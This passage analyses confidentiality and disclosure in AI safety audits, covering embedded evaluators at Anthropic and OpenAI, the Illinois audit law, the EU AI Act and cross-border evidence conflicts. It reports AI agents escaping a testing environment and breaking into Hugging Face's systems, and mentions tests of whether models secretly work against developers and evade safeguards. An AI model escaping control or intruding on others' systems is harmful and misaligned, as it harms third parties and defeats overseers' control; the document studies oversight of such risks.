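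The FCC's new rule is poorly suited to resolving secrecy conflicts. A mutual recognition agreement requires each side to accept the other's test results, but it doesn't lift any criminal law on professional or trade secrets. Steptoe's *FCC Adopts Geographic Limits on Equipment Testing* (2026) lists Hong Kong, where EY spent years resisting an order for papers from the mainland, among the economies that currently qualify. A laboratory there that tests a Shenzhen company's phone could hold documents that the company is not free to send abroad.

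Devices that the FCC authorises before the deadline stay authorised, and the laboratories that tested them keep the test records. If one of those devices turns out to interfere with aircraft radios in 2030, the FCC can order a new test, but it will have to request the original records from a Chinese laboratory that no longer has any business with the FCC.

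## Confidentiality and disclosure in AI safety audits

Rules set at least some of what financial, food and medical-device auditors must report and to whom, but outsiders who examine AI developers mostly work under private contracts. An AI safety audit is an independent examination of a developer's models or safety practices that uses non-public information. No American state or federal law will require one until 2028. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information can't replace such audits, because many details of how a company builds and guards its most capable models are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They write that developers who grant deeper access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

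### The Hugging Face investigation

In the summer of 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, investigate. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) summarise the terms in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

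Reuters reported in October that the original plan was for two days. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit. After OpenAI commented on the draft, METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone, but they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also admitted that their drafting and redacting had been influenced by a worry that other developers might not invite outsiders in after a serious incident if they were too hard on OpenAI. A listed company's financial auditor has less reason to worry about this, because the law requires the company to have an audit.

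Confidentiality also affects the developer's own staff. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the METR report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, colleagues who know of them will probably share less with future assessors.

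### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working on its premises as embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture (internal design) are off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because assessors may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share architectural details when a question requires them, after internal approval.

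Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information, according to the announcement quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

In return, METR's team accepted binding agreements and works apart from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. METR already had a system for this, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed.

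The new access fills a gap in METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which the reviewers had seen through other collaborations. They had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

METR is the only evaluator in Anthropic's top tier, and the others have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute.

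Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners are there by statute, so a bank can't send them away. American law also makes it a crime for an examiner to reveal the names of a bank's borrowers without permission. METR's team works only under an agreement with Anthropic, which Anthropic could presumably decline to renew.

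### OpenAI's four agreements

In mid-November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and saved intermediate versions of models. OpenAI can redact confidential information and, according to its announcement, ask assessors to delay publication.

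Each assessor has a narrow task. Six Apollo staff will spend four months testing whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for its results. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

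Under the terms Apollo has described, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or endangers intellectual property. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names.

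Under the most unusual term, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Financial auditors also ask a client's management to confirm important matters in writing. Under international auditing standards, if management refuses to confirm that it has given the auditor all relevant information, the auditor must decline to give any opinion on the accounts. That hurts the client, which needs the opinion. A refusal by OpenAI would only add a sentence to Apollo's report, and it might keep more damaging information out.

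OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors employee-level access in September, but thezvi argues that these agreements fall well short of that. They are brief, give no access to the company's internal chat and limit whom assessors may talk to. None covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and he regards checking this as an evaluator's main job. He still welcomes the agreements as a start. His criticism seems right about scope, because most of this work is technical testing of particular models, which wouldn't reveal that a company had skipped its own review before a release. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors examine the whole organisation.

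### Negotiating over publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position. Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

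The companies feared that embedded staff could carry trade secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the assessors work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure has parallels in other professions, but it would shrink an already small field, since METR is the only assessor embedded at both companies.

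Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in technology companies' contracts, and this one does not give the developer a veto over the report itself. But its effect depends largely on how the contract defines confidential information. If the definition covers anything non-public that the firm learns on the premises, the developer can block almost every fact that could support a critical finding, leaving the firm with only its opinions to publish.

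Confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that a court or statute compels, and evaluators' contracts may well do so too. Few outsiders have read those contracts, so it's hard to tell what an evaluator must do when subpoenaed, including whether it must first warn the developer. The question could come up soon, because California sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents that it says showed a loss of control. One was the Hugging Face breach, and the state's lawyers would have an obvious reason to request notes from the only outside investigators of that breach.

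### What withheld access costs an auditor

Disputes over trade secrets would matter less if auditors could do their job from outside, so Goyal and colleagues measured how much access an audit needs. They trained small neural networks, called probes, as auditors and varied three resources: the probe's access to the audited model, the number of queries it could make, and its size. Probes with the least access received only the model's answers, while those with more access received its internal activity, layer by layer.

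One task tested whether the probes could detect a classifier that treated two groups differently. Across 1,650 small classifiers, more queries and larger probes helped more than deeper access, so a developer that wants to keep its architecture secret could offer more queries instead of deeper access. Another task tested whether the probes could tell if a developer had reported the model's real answer to a question or substituted its answer to a different one. Access to the model's internals was decisive in this task. When probes were used to detect lies in four large language models, most of the benefit came from the first internal layer they could access.

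The experiments were small simulations that did not cover documents or interviews, which matter more for checking whether a company follows its own rules. A probe's success also shows only the minimum a good auditor could achieve. Still, the results suggest that a developer's refusal to show a model's internals weakens an audit most when the auditor has reason to distrust the developer.

### Pairs that cross a border

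Most of the announced embedded assessors are American organisations working for American companies. The two exceptions are Apollo, which began in London, and Faculty, a London firm owned by Accenture.

| Developer | Assessor | Company's power over publication | Crosses a border? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Redactions in predefined categories | No |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Approval required | No |
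| Anthropic | Faculty | Terms still open in October 2026 | Yes, UK |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Redactions; attestation of interviews | Yes, UK |
| OpenAI | METR | Redactions | No |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Redactions; nothing public on internal-only models | No |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Redactions | No |

Apollo Research may be moving out of this category. *About Apollo* records that the company became a public benefit corporation in 2026 and opened an office in San Francisco. If its American staff do the work and the files stay at OpenAI, little audit material may reach Britain.

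METR has piloted risk assessments with Google DeepMind, which is based in London. It also receives money from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and has a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss of control. METR therefore holds confidential information about companies that the AI Office regulates, while also getting a small part of its income from that office. It accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses free access to their models.

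Governments also test models directly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements under which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested safeguards against biological misuse and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security vulnerabilities in one of OpenAI's agents. Because AISI is a public body, its records are subject to British rules on official information as well as to its agreement with OpenAI.

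### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first American state to require third-party audits of AI models. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Public Act 104-0538, requires audits of "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

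From 2028, such a developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who understand frontier model safety. It must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase that has a settled meaning for accounts, but the standards for AI safety are still at an early stage.

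The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer can attach security rules to that access to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can require confidentiality, make the auditor read documents on its premises, and restrict taking notes or copying, keeping and removing material. An auditor under the strictest rules might finish the job with almost no working papers. American financial auditors must keep theirs for at least seven years. Here the duty to keep records falls on the developer, which must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

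The report must describe whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, its internal controls, the auditor's conflicts of interest and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's Attorney General and emergency management agency.

The developer, rather than the auditor, decides what to redact. It may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. Foreign law is not one of these grounds, so a developer that wanted to remove a passage because of a Chinese or French prohibition would have to rely on one of them. The published version must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far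 as that reason permits.

If an auditor finds that a developer released a model without finishing the test of biological-weapon risk that its framework promised, the developer could reasonably redact how the test works. Redacting the finding itself would be harder to defend, but nobody outside would know the report had contained it. METR's voluntary agreement with Anthropic lets it dispute redactions publicly, but the Act does not give auditors that right.

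#### What the state can obtain

The Act exempts several kinds of record from public-records requests, including any unredacted audit report that the Attorney General or the agency possesses, and an auditor's "work papers, notes, or derivative documents" to the extent that they "come into the possession" of either. But no provision requires anyone to give these documents to either office. Either office can request the report, and the developer must then provide it "with redactions". DLA Piper likewise finds no explicit right for any state body to see an unredacted copy.

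The legislators evidently expected some papers to reach the state, perhaps because a developer or auditor volunteers them. The Attorney General could also seek them through discovery in a lawsuit. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the Act, which run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can be penalized for, among other things, skipping the audit, failing to publish a compliant document, or breaking its own framework. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the Act, and it does not penalize auditors for bad or missing audits.

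A separate provision bars large developers from building or operating frontier models in Illinois without an annual disclosure statement, and the penalty for a late or false statement is $1,000 a day. Another provision lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal rule instead, if the state agency has designated one. The federal rule must require independent audits, and a developer that chooses this option and breaks the rule also violates the Illinois Act.

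The auditor has no duty to report its findings to the state. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An auditor could report an incident through the route open to the public, but the Act doesn't release it from its contract. The whistleblower section stops developers from silencing their own risk staff, but probably doesn't cover an auditor's staff. A related amendment protects any employee from retaliation by their employer for reporting a violation. That would help a junior auditor against the audit firm, but not against a developer that sued for breach of confidence.

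### California and New York

California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on the same day as the Illinois Act. Neither law requires an audit. California requires a large developer to explain in its published framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report before each release the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can satisfy the reporting duty by saying so. An earlier version of the California bill would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

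DLA Piper describes the three laws as very similar apart from the audits. Developers in all three states must send officials assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents. According to Goyal and colleagues, however, the Hugging Face breach did not trigger California's reporting duty, which centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk. If the developer does not report such an event, what the state learns about it depends largely on what the outside investigators are allowed to publish.

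### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest powers over AI developers so far, though it does not require an independent audit of the most capable models. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot. If this information isn't enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code.

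The duties on these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses documents or access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. There is little enforcement practice to judge by yet.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request documents about a general-purpose AI model only from the model's provider. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can demand documents from the auditors of large online platforms, but it has no equivalent power over a firm that a provider hires to test its model. To get the evaluator's notes, the Commission would have to ask the provider, which may not have them.

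Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep what they learn confidential, particularly trade secrets and source code. This rule covers experts the Commission appoints, but probably not an evaluator working for a developer, since the evaluator's task comes from a contract. The article does not affect obligations to provide information under the criminal law of the member states. It also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements, but this does not change the evaluator's own duties.

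The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that the Commission published in July 2025 as a way to show compliance, provides for private evaluators. Signatories with the riskiest models agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find any evaluators in time. They pass the evaluators' reports to the AI Office only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. So a clause like the one Reuters saw could keep a report from the regulator as well as from the public. Meta refused to sign the code when it opened for signature.

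### The White House accord and Congress

In late September 2026 President Trump and leading AI executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included independent evaluation among its four safety measures. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI among the signatories. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It did not specify how evaluators should work or what they may publish. OpenAI cites it as one reason for its November agreements. An assessor seeking more access could embarrass a signatory by citing the accord but could not enforce it in court.

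Congress has not enacted an audit requirement. The most detailed proposal that DLA Piper describes is the "Great American AI Act", a bipartisan discussion draft from two members. It would have the federal government license and oversee independent verification organisations, which large developers would hire to audit them. Virginia has told its officials to study the same idea.

### What financial auditors have that AI auditors lack

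Financial auditors belong to a licensed profession, but anyone can offer to audit an AI developer, and the Illinois test of competence lets the developer choose the auditor it pays. Current evaluators set their own rules. Apollo Research, for example, excludes staff with a financial interest in the company it is evaluating and shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. But an evaluator that breaks its own rules loses its reputation, whereas an accountant who breaks professional rules could lose the right to practise.

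AI auditors generally have no criminal duty of secrecy like the one that binds Belgian auditors. American law punishes the theft of trade secrets with up to ten years in prison, but only if the offender intends to benefit someone other than the owner economically and intends or knows that the owner will be harmed. An assessor who sold a model's architecture to a rival would fit that description much better than one who published a worrying test result. Since 2016, federal law has also protected individuals from trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The protection does not mention foreign officials or breach-of-contract claims.

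AI auditors also have no duty to report wrongdoing to the state, whereas American auditors of listed companies have had one since 1995. If an auditor of a listed company finds a material illegal act and the board fails to deal with it, the auditor must report this to the board, which has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must. An Illinois AI auditor who found that a developer was hiding a loss of control would put the finding in the report and give it to the developer.

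AI auditing also has no equivalent of the PCAOB to inspect auditors' files. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They want companies to give full reports to their boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public sees a summary or redacted version. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would gain work from a larger audit market, but the overseer could also withdraw their accreditation.

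An overseer can inspect audit files only if auditors keep them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers protect their most sensitive material by showing it on their own premises to only part of the audit team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The proposed overseer would then have to inspect some audits there too, or accept that it cannot see some of the evidence.

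## Would the same conflict arise for AI safety audits?

Nobody has reported a foreign authority demanding an AI evaluator's records, so any answer has to come from applying existing laws to cases that have not happened yet. The argument that evaluators will end up in the accountants' position has four premises, which match the conditions for a true conflict:

1. Evaluators hold non-public material about a developer, or have the right to obtain it.
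2. Courts or regulators in other countries can compel evaluators to disclose it.
3. A law that binds evaluators forbids the disclosure.
4. Evaluators have no lawful way to disclose it, whether by consent, a statutory gateway or an access agreement.

Most AI safety evaluators today cannot successfully argue that the law forbids disclosure, because only a contract binds them to secrecy. But that argument may succeed for an evaluator in France or China, or for one whose material falls under American export controls.

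### What evaluators hold

A foreign authority could want an AI evaluator's working papers even though it can ask the developer for the audit report. Authorities could also get financial audit reports from the audited companies, but they still wanted the working papers, partly to check the auditor. Similarly, an investigator who wondered how much OpenAI's comments had changed the report on the Hugging Face breach would need METR and Redwood Research's drafts.

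However, evaluators may have few documents to hand over. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, distinguish four levels of access. An evaluator with black-box access can only ask questions and read the answers, while one with grey-box access can also see some of the model's internal activity. "De facto white-box" access lets an evaluator run any test but not copy the model's parameters, and white-box access is unrestricted. An evaluator with de facto white-box access can therefore examine a model thoroughly and leave with only the results. Tlaie and Farrell regarded on-site work as preferable but not yet feasible. By October 2026, METR's staff were doing it at Anthropic.

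Good security also reduces what an evaluator keeps. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists the risks of giving outsiders access, including model theft, accidental exposure and access that persists after the work ends. The project was supported by Google and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its proposed safeguards rest on principles such as collecting as little data as possible and limiting how long access lasts. An evaluator that follows them strictly could truthfully tell a foreign court that it has nothing to produce. Even a court that applies the practical-ability test would get little, because the developer could refuse to supply copies.

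Many evaluators test models remotely, so their own computers hold the prompts, answers, scores and correspondence with the developer. A court can also question an evaluator's staff about what they remember, even if they were not allowed to copy it.

### Who can compel an evaluator

Specialised AI regulators mostly can't make auditors hand over their files. The EU's powers apply to the developer, and Illinois neither registers auditors nor requires this of them. No law on AI audits imposes duties on foreign evaluators like those the Sarbanes-Oxley Act imposes on foreign accounting firms.

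Ordinary courts have wider powers, because anyone with relevant evidence can be a witness. An American court gained jurisdiction over Price Waterhouse's British firm through a single visiting partner. An evaluator that opens an office near its clients is easier for the local courts to reach, at least for the work it does there. Regulators with general investigative powers are in a similar position to courts. If a developer listed its shares in Hong Kong and the SFC suspected it of misleading investors about safety, the SFC could send a notice to an evaluator there.

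The objection that few authorities have power over foreign auditors therefore holds for AI law but not for litigation. It would also weaken quickly if legislators copied the registration rules of financial auditing for AI auditors.

### What forbids disclosure, and what permits it

A developer can waive contractual confidentiality, and a court order normally overrides it. If the contract allows disclosures that the law requires, the evaluator does not breach it by obeying the order. If a badly drafted clause allows only disclosures required by the developer's own country, the evaluator might owe damages for obeying a foreign court, but it would not have committed a crime.

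Blocking statutes apply regardless of profession. Article 1 bis of the French law binds anyone who gathers certain information for foreign proceedings, and Article 36 of China's Data Security Law covers any data stored in China. An AI evaluator in either country therefore has the same problem as an accountant there. Britain, where Apollo Research and Faculty were founded, has no standing ban like these. Under a 1980 statute, its ministers can still forbid a company to hand documents to a foreign court, but only case by case.

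If a law forbids disclosure, an evaluator is worse off than a financial auditor. Article 47 of the EU's audit directive, which lets member states share audit papers with foreign regulators, covers only statutory audits of accounts, and the PCAOB's thirty agreements cover only accounting firms. British and American government institutes have agreements with developers on testing models, but these do not give a foreign regulator a way to obtain an evaluator's file.

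### An EU request about an American model

The EU AI Office cannot demand records from a British or American evaluator that tested an American developer's model before release, even if it suspects that the developer understated the model's danger.

The European Commission may not need the auditor's files, because it can test the model itself. Its regulation on how it obtains access to models and appoints independent experts took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. CMS, commenting on the draft, noted that the Commission could require access to source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the servers that host the model. Developers may resist, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from a British defence think tank, reports that they are reluctant to give the Commission's AI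 Office access because it is a regulator.

There is no true conflict in this case, because the AI Office cannot compel the evaluator to hand over the material it holds, no law forbids the evaluator to answer, and the developer can consent. In practice, though, the AI Office may not get the evidence. If the evaluator tested an early version that the developer has since deleted, nobody can repeat the test, and the evaluator's notes may be the only record.

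The EU has already solved this for online platforms by giving the Commission power to demand information from the platforms' auditors. Parliament and the member states would have to add the same power to the AI Act. Developers could act sooner by letting evaluators answer the AI Office's questions under their contracts. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) might encourage them, since its signatories recognise that confidentiality obligations survive "to the extent required by Union law". Under that wording, an American contract would do little to keep information from the AI Office unless EU law also protected it, for instance as a trade secret. But the code's commitment on evaluators' reports lets existing confidentiality obligations limit what the AI Office receives.

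### A French developer under Illinois law

From 2028, the Illinois Act could require a large French developer to send a redacted audit report to the state's Attorney General every year. The French prohibition on gathering evidence for foreign proceedings probably does not apply, because a routine annual report is not evidence for any particular proceeding. The French law also prohibits giving a foreign authority technical information if the disclosure could harm France's security or essential economic interests. This prohibition might cover a report that described weaknesses in a model used by the French army.

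Illinois does not accept foreign law as a ground for redaction. But the developer may redact trade secrets and cybersecurity risks, which would usually cover any passage that endangers French security. The developer must publish within 30 days of receiving the report, and SISSE, the French economic security office, has a month to give its opinion, so a careful developer would consult SISSE before the auditor finishes. These rules do not put the auditor in conflict with French law, provided it gives its report only to its client.

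If the Attorney General investigated whether the developer broke its own safety framework and wanted the auditor's notes as evidence, Article 1 bis would clearly apply. If the auditor is a French firm that keeps its files in Paris, French law forbids it to hand over the notes. An Illinois court can compel the firm to produce them only if the court has jurisdiction over it, which might depend on where the firm did the work or whether it has an American office.

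The Hague Evidence Convention might offer a way out. It covers "civil or commercial matters", and only a judicial authority can send a request under it, so the Attorney General would need a judge's help. A suit between companies qualifies, but a state's suit for penalties is more doubtful. If the French authorities decided that it did not qualify, no treaty route would be open and the French auditor would face a true conflict. An American judge would probably order disclosure anyway after weighing the usual factors, given how seldom France has enforced the law.

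The result changes if the auditor is American and took its notes home. The developer probably acted lawfully in giving the auditor the information for an audit, and the Attorney General can subpoena the notes in the United States. Belgian audit papers are exposed in the same way once they are sent abroad for a group audit. A French developer might insist that auditors work in Paris and leave their notes there, which the Illinois Act seems to permit. If it did so to keep evidence from the state, an American court could find that it had courted the legal impediment, as the Supreme Court warned in *Rogers*.

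France could remove the conflict more easily than Illinois could. A state cannot make treaties, and a memorandum signed by its Attorney General would not override French law. But Article 1 bis applies subject to other French laws and regulations, so France could create a legal channel for AI audit evidence, modelled on Article 47, in which a French authority forwards the papers. Illinois could then agree to request them through that channel. A federal audit law would also help, because developers could follow it instead of the Illinois rule, and one federal body could negotiate for the whole country.

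### A Chinese developer

A foreign evaluator may have no evidence about a Chinese developer to give a European or American authority. Chinese law on data collection may require permission for an on-site audit, and Chinese authorities have already ended factory audits by forbidding companies to cooperate with particular auditors. An evaluator that never gained access has no audit papers, so it faces no conflict over disclosing them.

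A Chinese evaluator that did the audit would hold papers it cannot lawfully give to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without approval. If it operates only in China, foreign authorities can do little to compel it. All four conditions are most likely to hold for the Chinese affiliate of an international firm, which has partners and clients abroad whom a foreign authority can pressure. Deloitte's Shanghai firm was in this position in the Longtop case. The developer also faces a conflict, because the EU can fine it for withholding documents that Chinese law forbids it to send. China's Ministry of Justice has already condemned two European inquiries for seeking information in China, and Decree 835 would not prevent it from condemning an inquiry under the AI Act.

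But many Chinese developers release their models' weights, which anyone can download and test without the developer's consent. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face. Hurel and colleagues report that the US government refocused its Center for AI Standards and Innovation on national security in 2025, and that the center's tasks now include looking for hidden backdoors in "adversaries' AI systems". For this kind of testing, outsiders have better access to an open Chinese model than most evaluators have to a closed American one. Outsiders can see the open model's internals, which Goyal and colleagues found decisive for catching a developer that substitutes one answer for another.

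Testing a model's weights can show what the model can do, but not whether the developer suffered an incident, skipped a promised test or has a stronger model that it has not released. The version the developer sells online may also have different safeguards. Testing outside China could still draw retaliation, since China banned cooperation with Altana, which works from foreign records.

The closest existing arrangement for evidence that remains inside the company is the 2022 protocol on American inspections of Chinese audit firms. Chinese ministries would have to approve something similar for AI, and they accepted the 2022 terms only when China's largest companies risked losing their American listings. The threat of exclusion from a market would probably be weaker for AI, because a regulator can order a developer to withdraw a model but can't recall weights that thousands of people have already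 copied.

### A plaintiff who wants test records

Suppose a German company sues a developer in Germany over damage that an AI agent caused, and wants the records of an American evaluator that had tested the agent. German courts order far less disclosure than American ones and have no direct power over the evaluator. The company can instead ask an American court for the records under Section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, which allows a federal district court to order anyone who "resides or is found" in its district to testify or produce documents for use in a foreign proceeding. The foreign court or any "interested person", such as a plaintiff, can request the order.

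In *Intel Corp. v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that an applicant under Section 1782 need not show that the foreign court could have ordered the same disclosure. The judge has discretion and considers whether the holder of the documents is a party to the foreign case, whether the foreign court would welcome the help, whether the applicant is trying to evade foreign limits on gathering evidence, and how burdensome the request is. The first factor would favor ordering an evaluator to disclose, because an evaluator is not a party and the foreign court cannot order it to produce anything, which makes American help more necessary. Section 1782 protects privileged material, but a confidentiality agreement does not create a privilege.

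The evaluator therefore holds the material and the court can order the evaluator to disclose it, but no law forbids disclosure. The judge can protect the developer's secrets with an order that limits who sees the records, much like an English confidentiality ring.

Section 1782 might also fill the gap in the AI Office's powers. In *Intel*, which involved a competition complaint to the European Commission, the Supreme Court treated the Commission as a tribunal, partly because courts review its decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Court of Justice has full power to review fines on AI developers, so the same reasoning could cover a case under the AI Act. The Commission, or a company that had complained to it, could then ask an American judge for an evaluator's notes that the Commission cannot demand itself. No court has decided this. Even if the reasoning applies,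 a judge could still refuse a complainant's request. In *Intel*, the Commission told the Supreme Court that it did not want the evidence, and the trial judge later refused the application.

US courts may be able to order disclosure of files held in London. In *In re del Valle Ruiz* (2019), the Second Circuit held that section 1782 can extend to documents held abroad if the court has jurisdiction over the person who controls them. The ruling does not bind courts in other circuits. If they follow it, Apollo Research's San Francisco office could expose some of Apollo's British records to foreign plaintiffs as well as American ones.

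An American plaintiff would find it harder to get records from an evaluator with no American presence. English courts accept requests under the Hague Convention only for documents that the plaintiff can describe individually, which limits the evidence but creates no conflict for the evaluator. Even a French evaluator could lawfully disclose records through the Convention, because a private claim for damages is clearly a civil matter. That process might be slow, however, and an American judge who refused to wait could still force the evaluator to choose between obeying the American order and obeying French law.

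The table below compares the four cases, with separate rows for the French developer's yearly report and the Attorney General's investigation. The conditions apply to the evaluator, since a developer may face a conflict when its evaluator does not.

| Case | Conditions that hold | Device that would help | Who would adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU request about an American model | Holds the material | Power to question evaluators, as for platform auditors | EU legislators |
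| French developer, yearly Illinois report | Holds the material | Early SISSE opinion and redaction | The developer |
| French developer, Attorney General's investigation | All, if a court can reach a French evaluator and the treaty does not apply | Gateway through a French authority | France, with Illinois or a federal body |
| Chinese developer | All, for a Chinese evaluator with exposure abroad and no approval | Inspection protocol; tests of released weights | Chinese ministries and foreign regulators |
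| Plaintiff seeking test records | Holds the material; a court can compel | Limits on who sees the records | The court |

### If accounting firms do the audits

Accounting firms could plausibly conduct AI audits. The Illinois Act requires "generally accepted auditing standards" and independence from the client, both of which accountants already know well. They would have to hire people who understand frontier models, however, and in some countries they would be bound by professional secrecy duties backed by criminal penalties.

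The effect is clearest in Belgium, where an auditor's professional secrecy would probably cover an AI audit too. In the earlier example of the EU's request about an American model, the conflict would arise if a Belgian audit firm had done the testing and a plaintiff in Boston wanted the file instead of the AI Office. The firm would hold the papers and an American court might have jurisdiction over it, but Belgian criminal law would forbid disclosure, and the client's permission might not help. Belgium has also never joined the Hague Evidence Convention. KPMG's Belgian firm said it was in the same position over Lernout & Hauspie, but its case had been weakened by an inspection in Belgium, which is absent from this example.

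German law would cause less trouble, because the client's consent releases a licensed auditor from the duty of secrecy. American firms have no comparable criminal duty. The danger is therefore limited to a few countries, but accounting networks divide work among their national firms, so an American firm that had its Brussels affiliate run the tests might be unable to obtain the results for a court.

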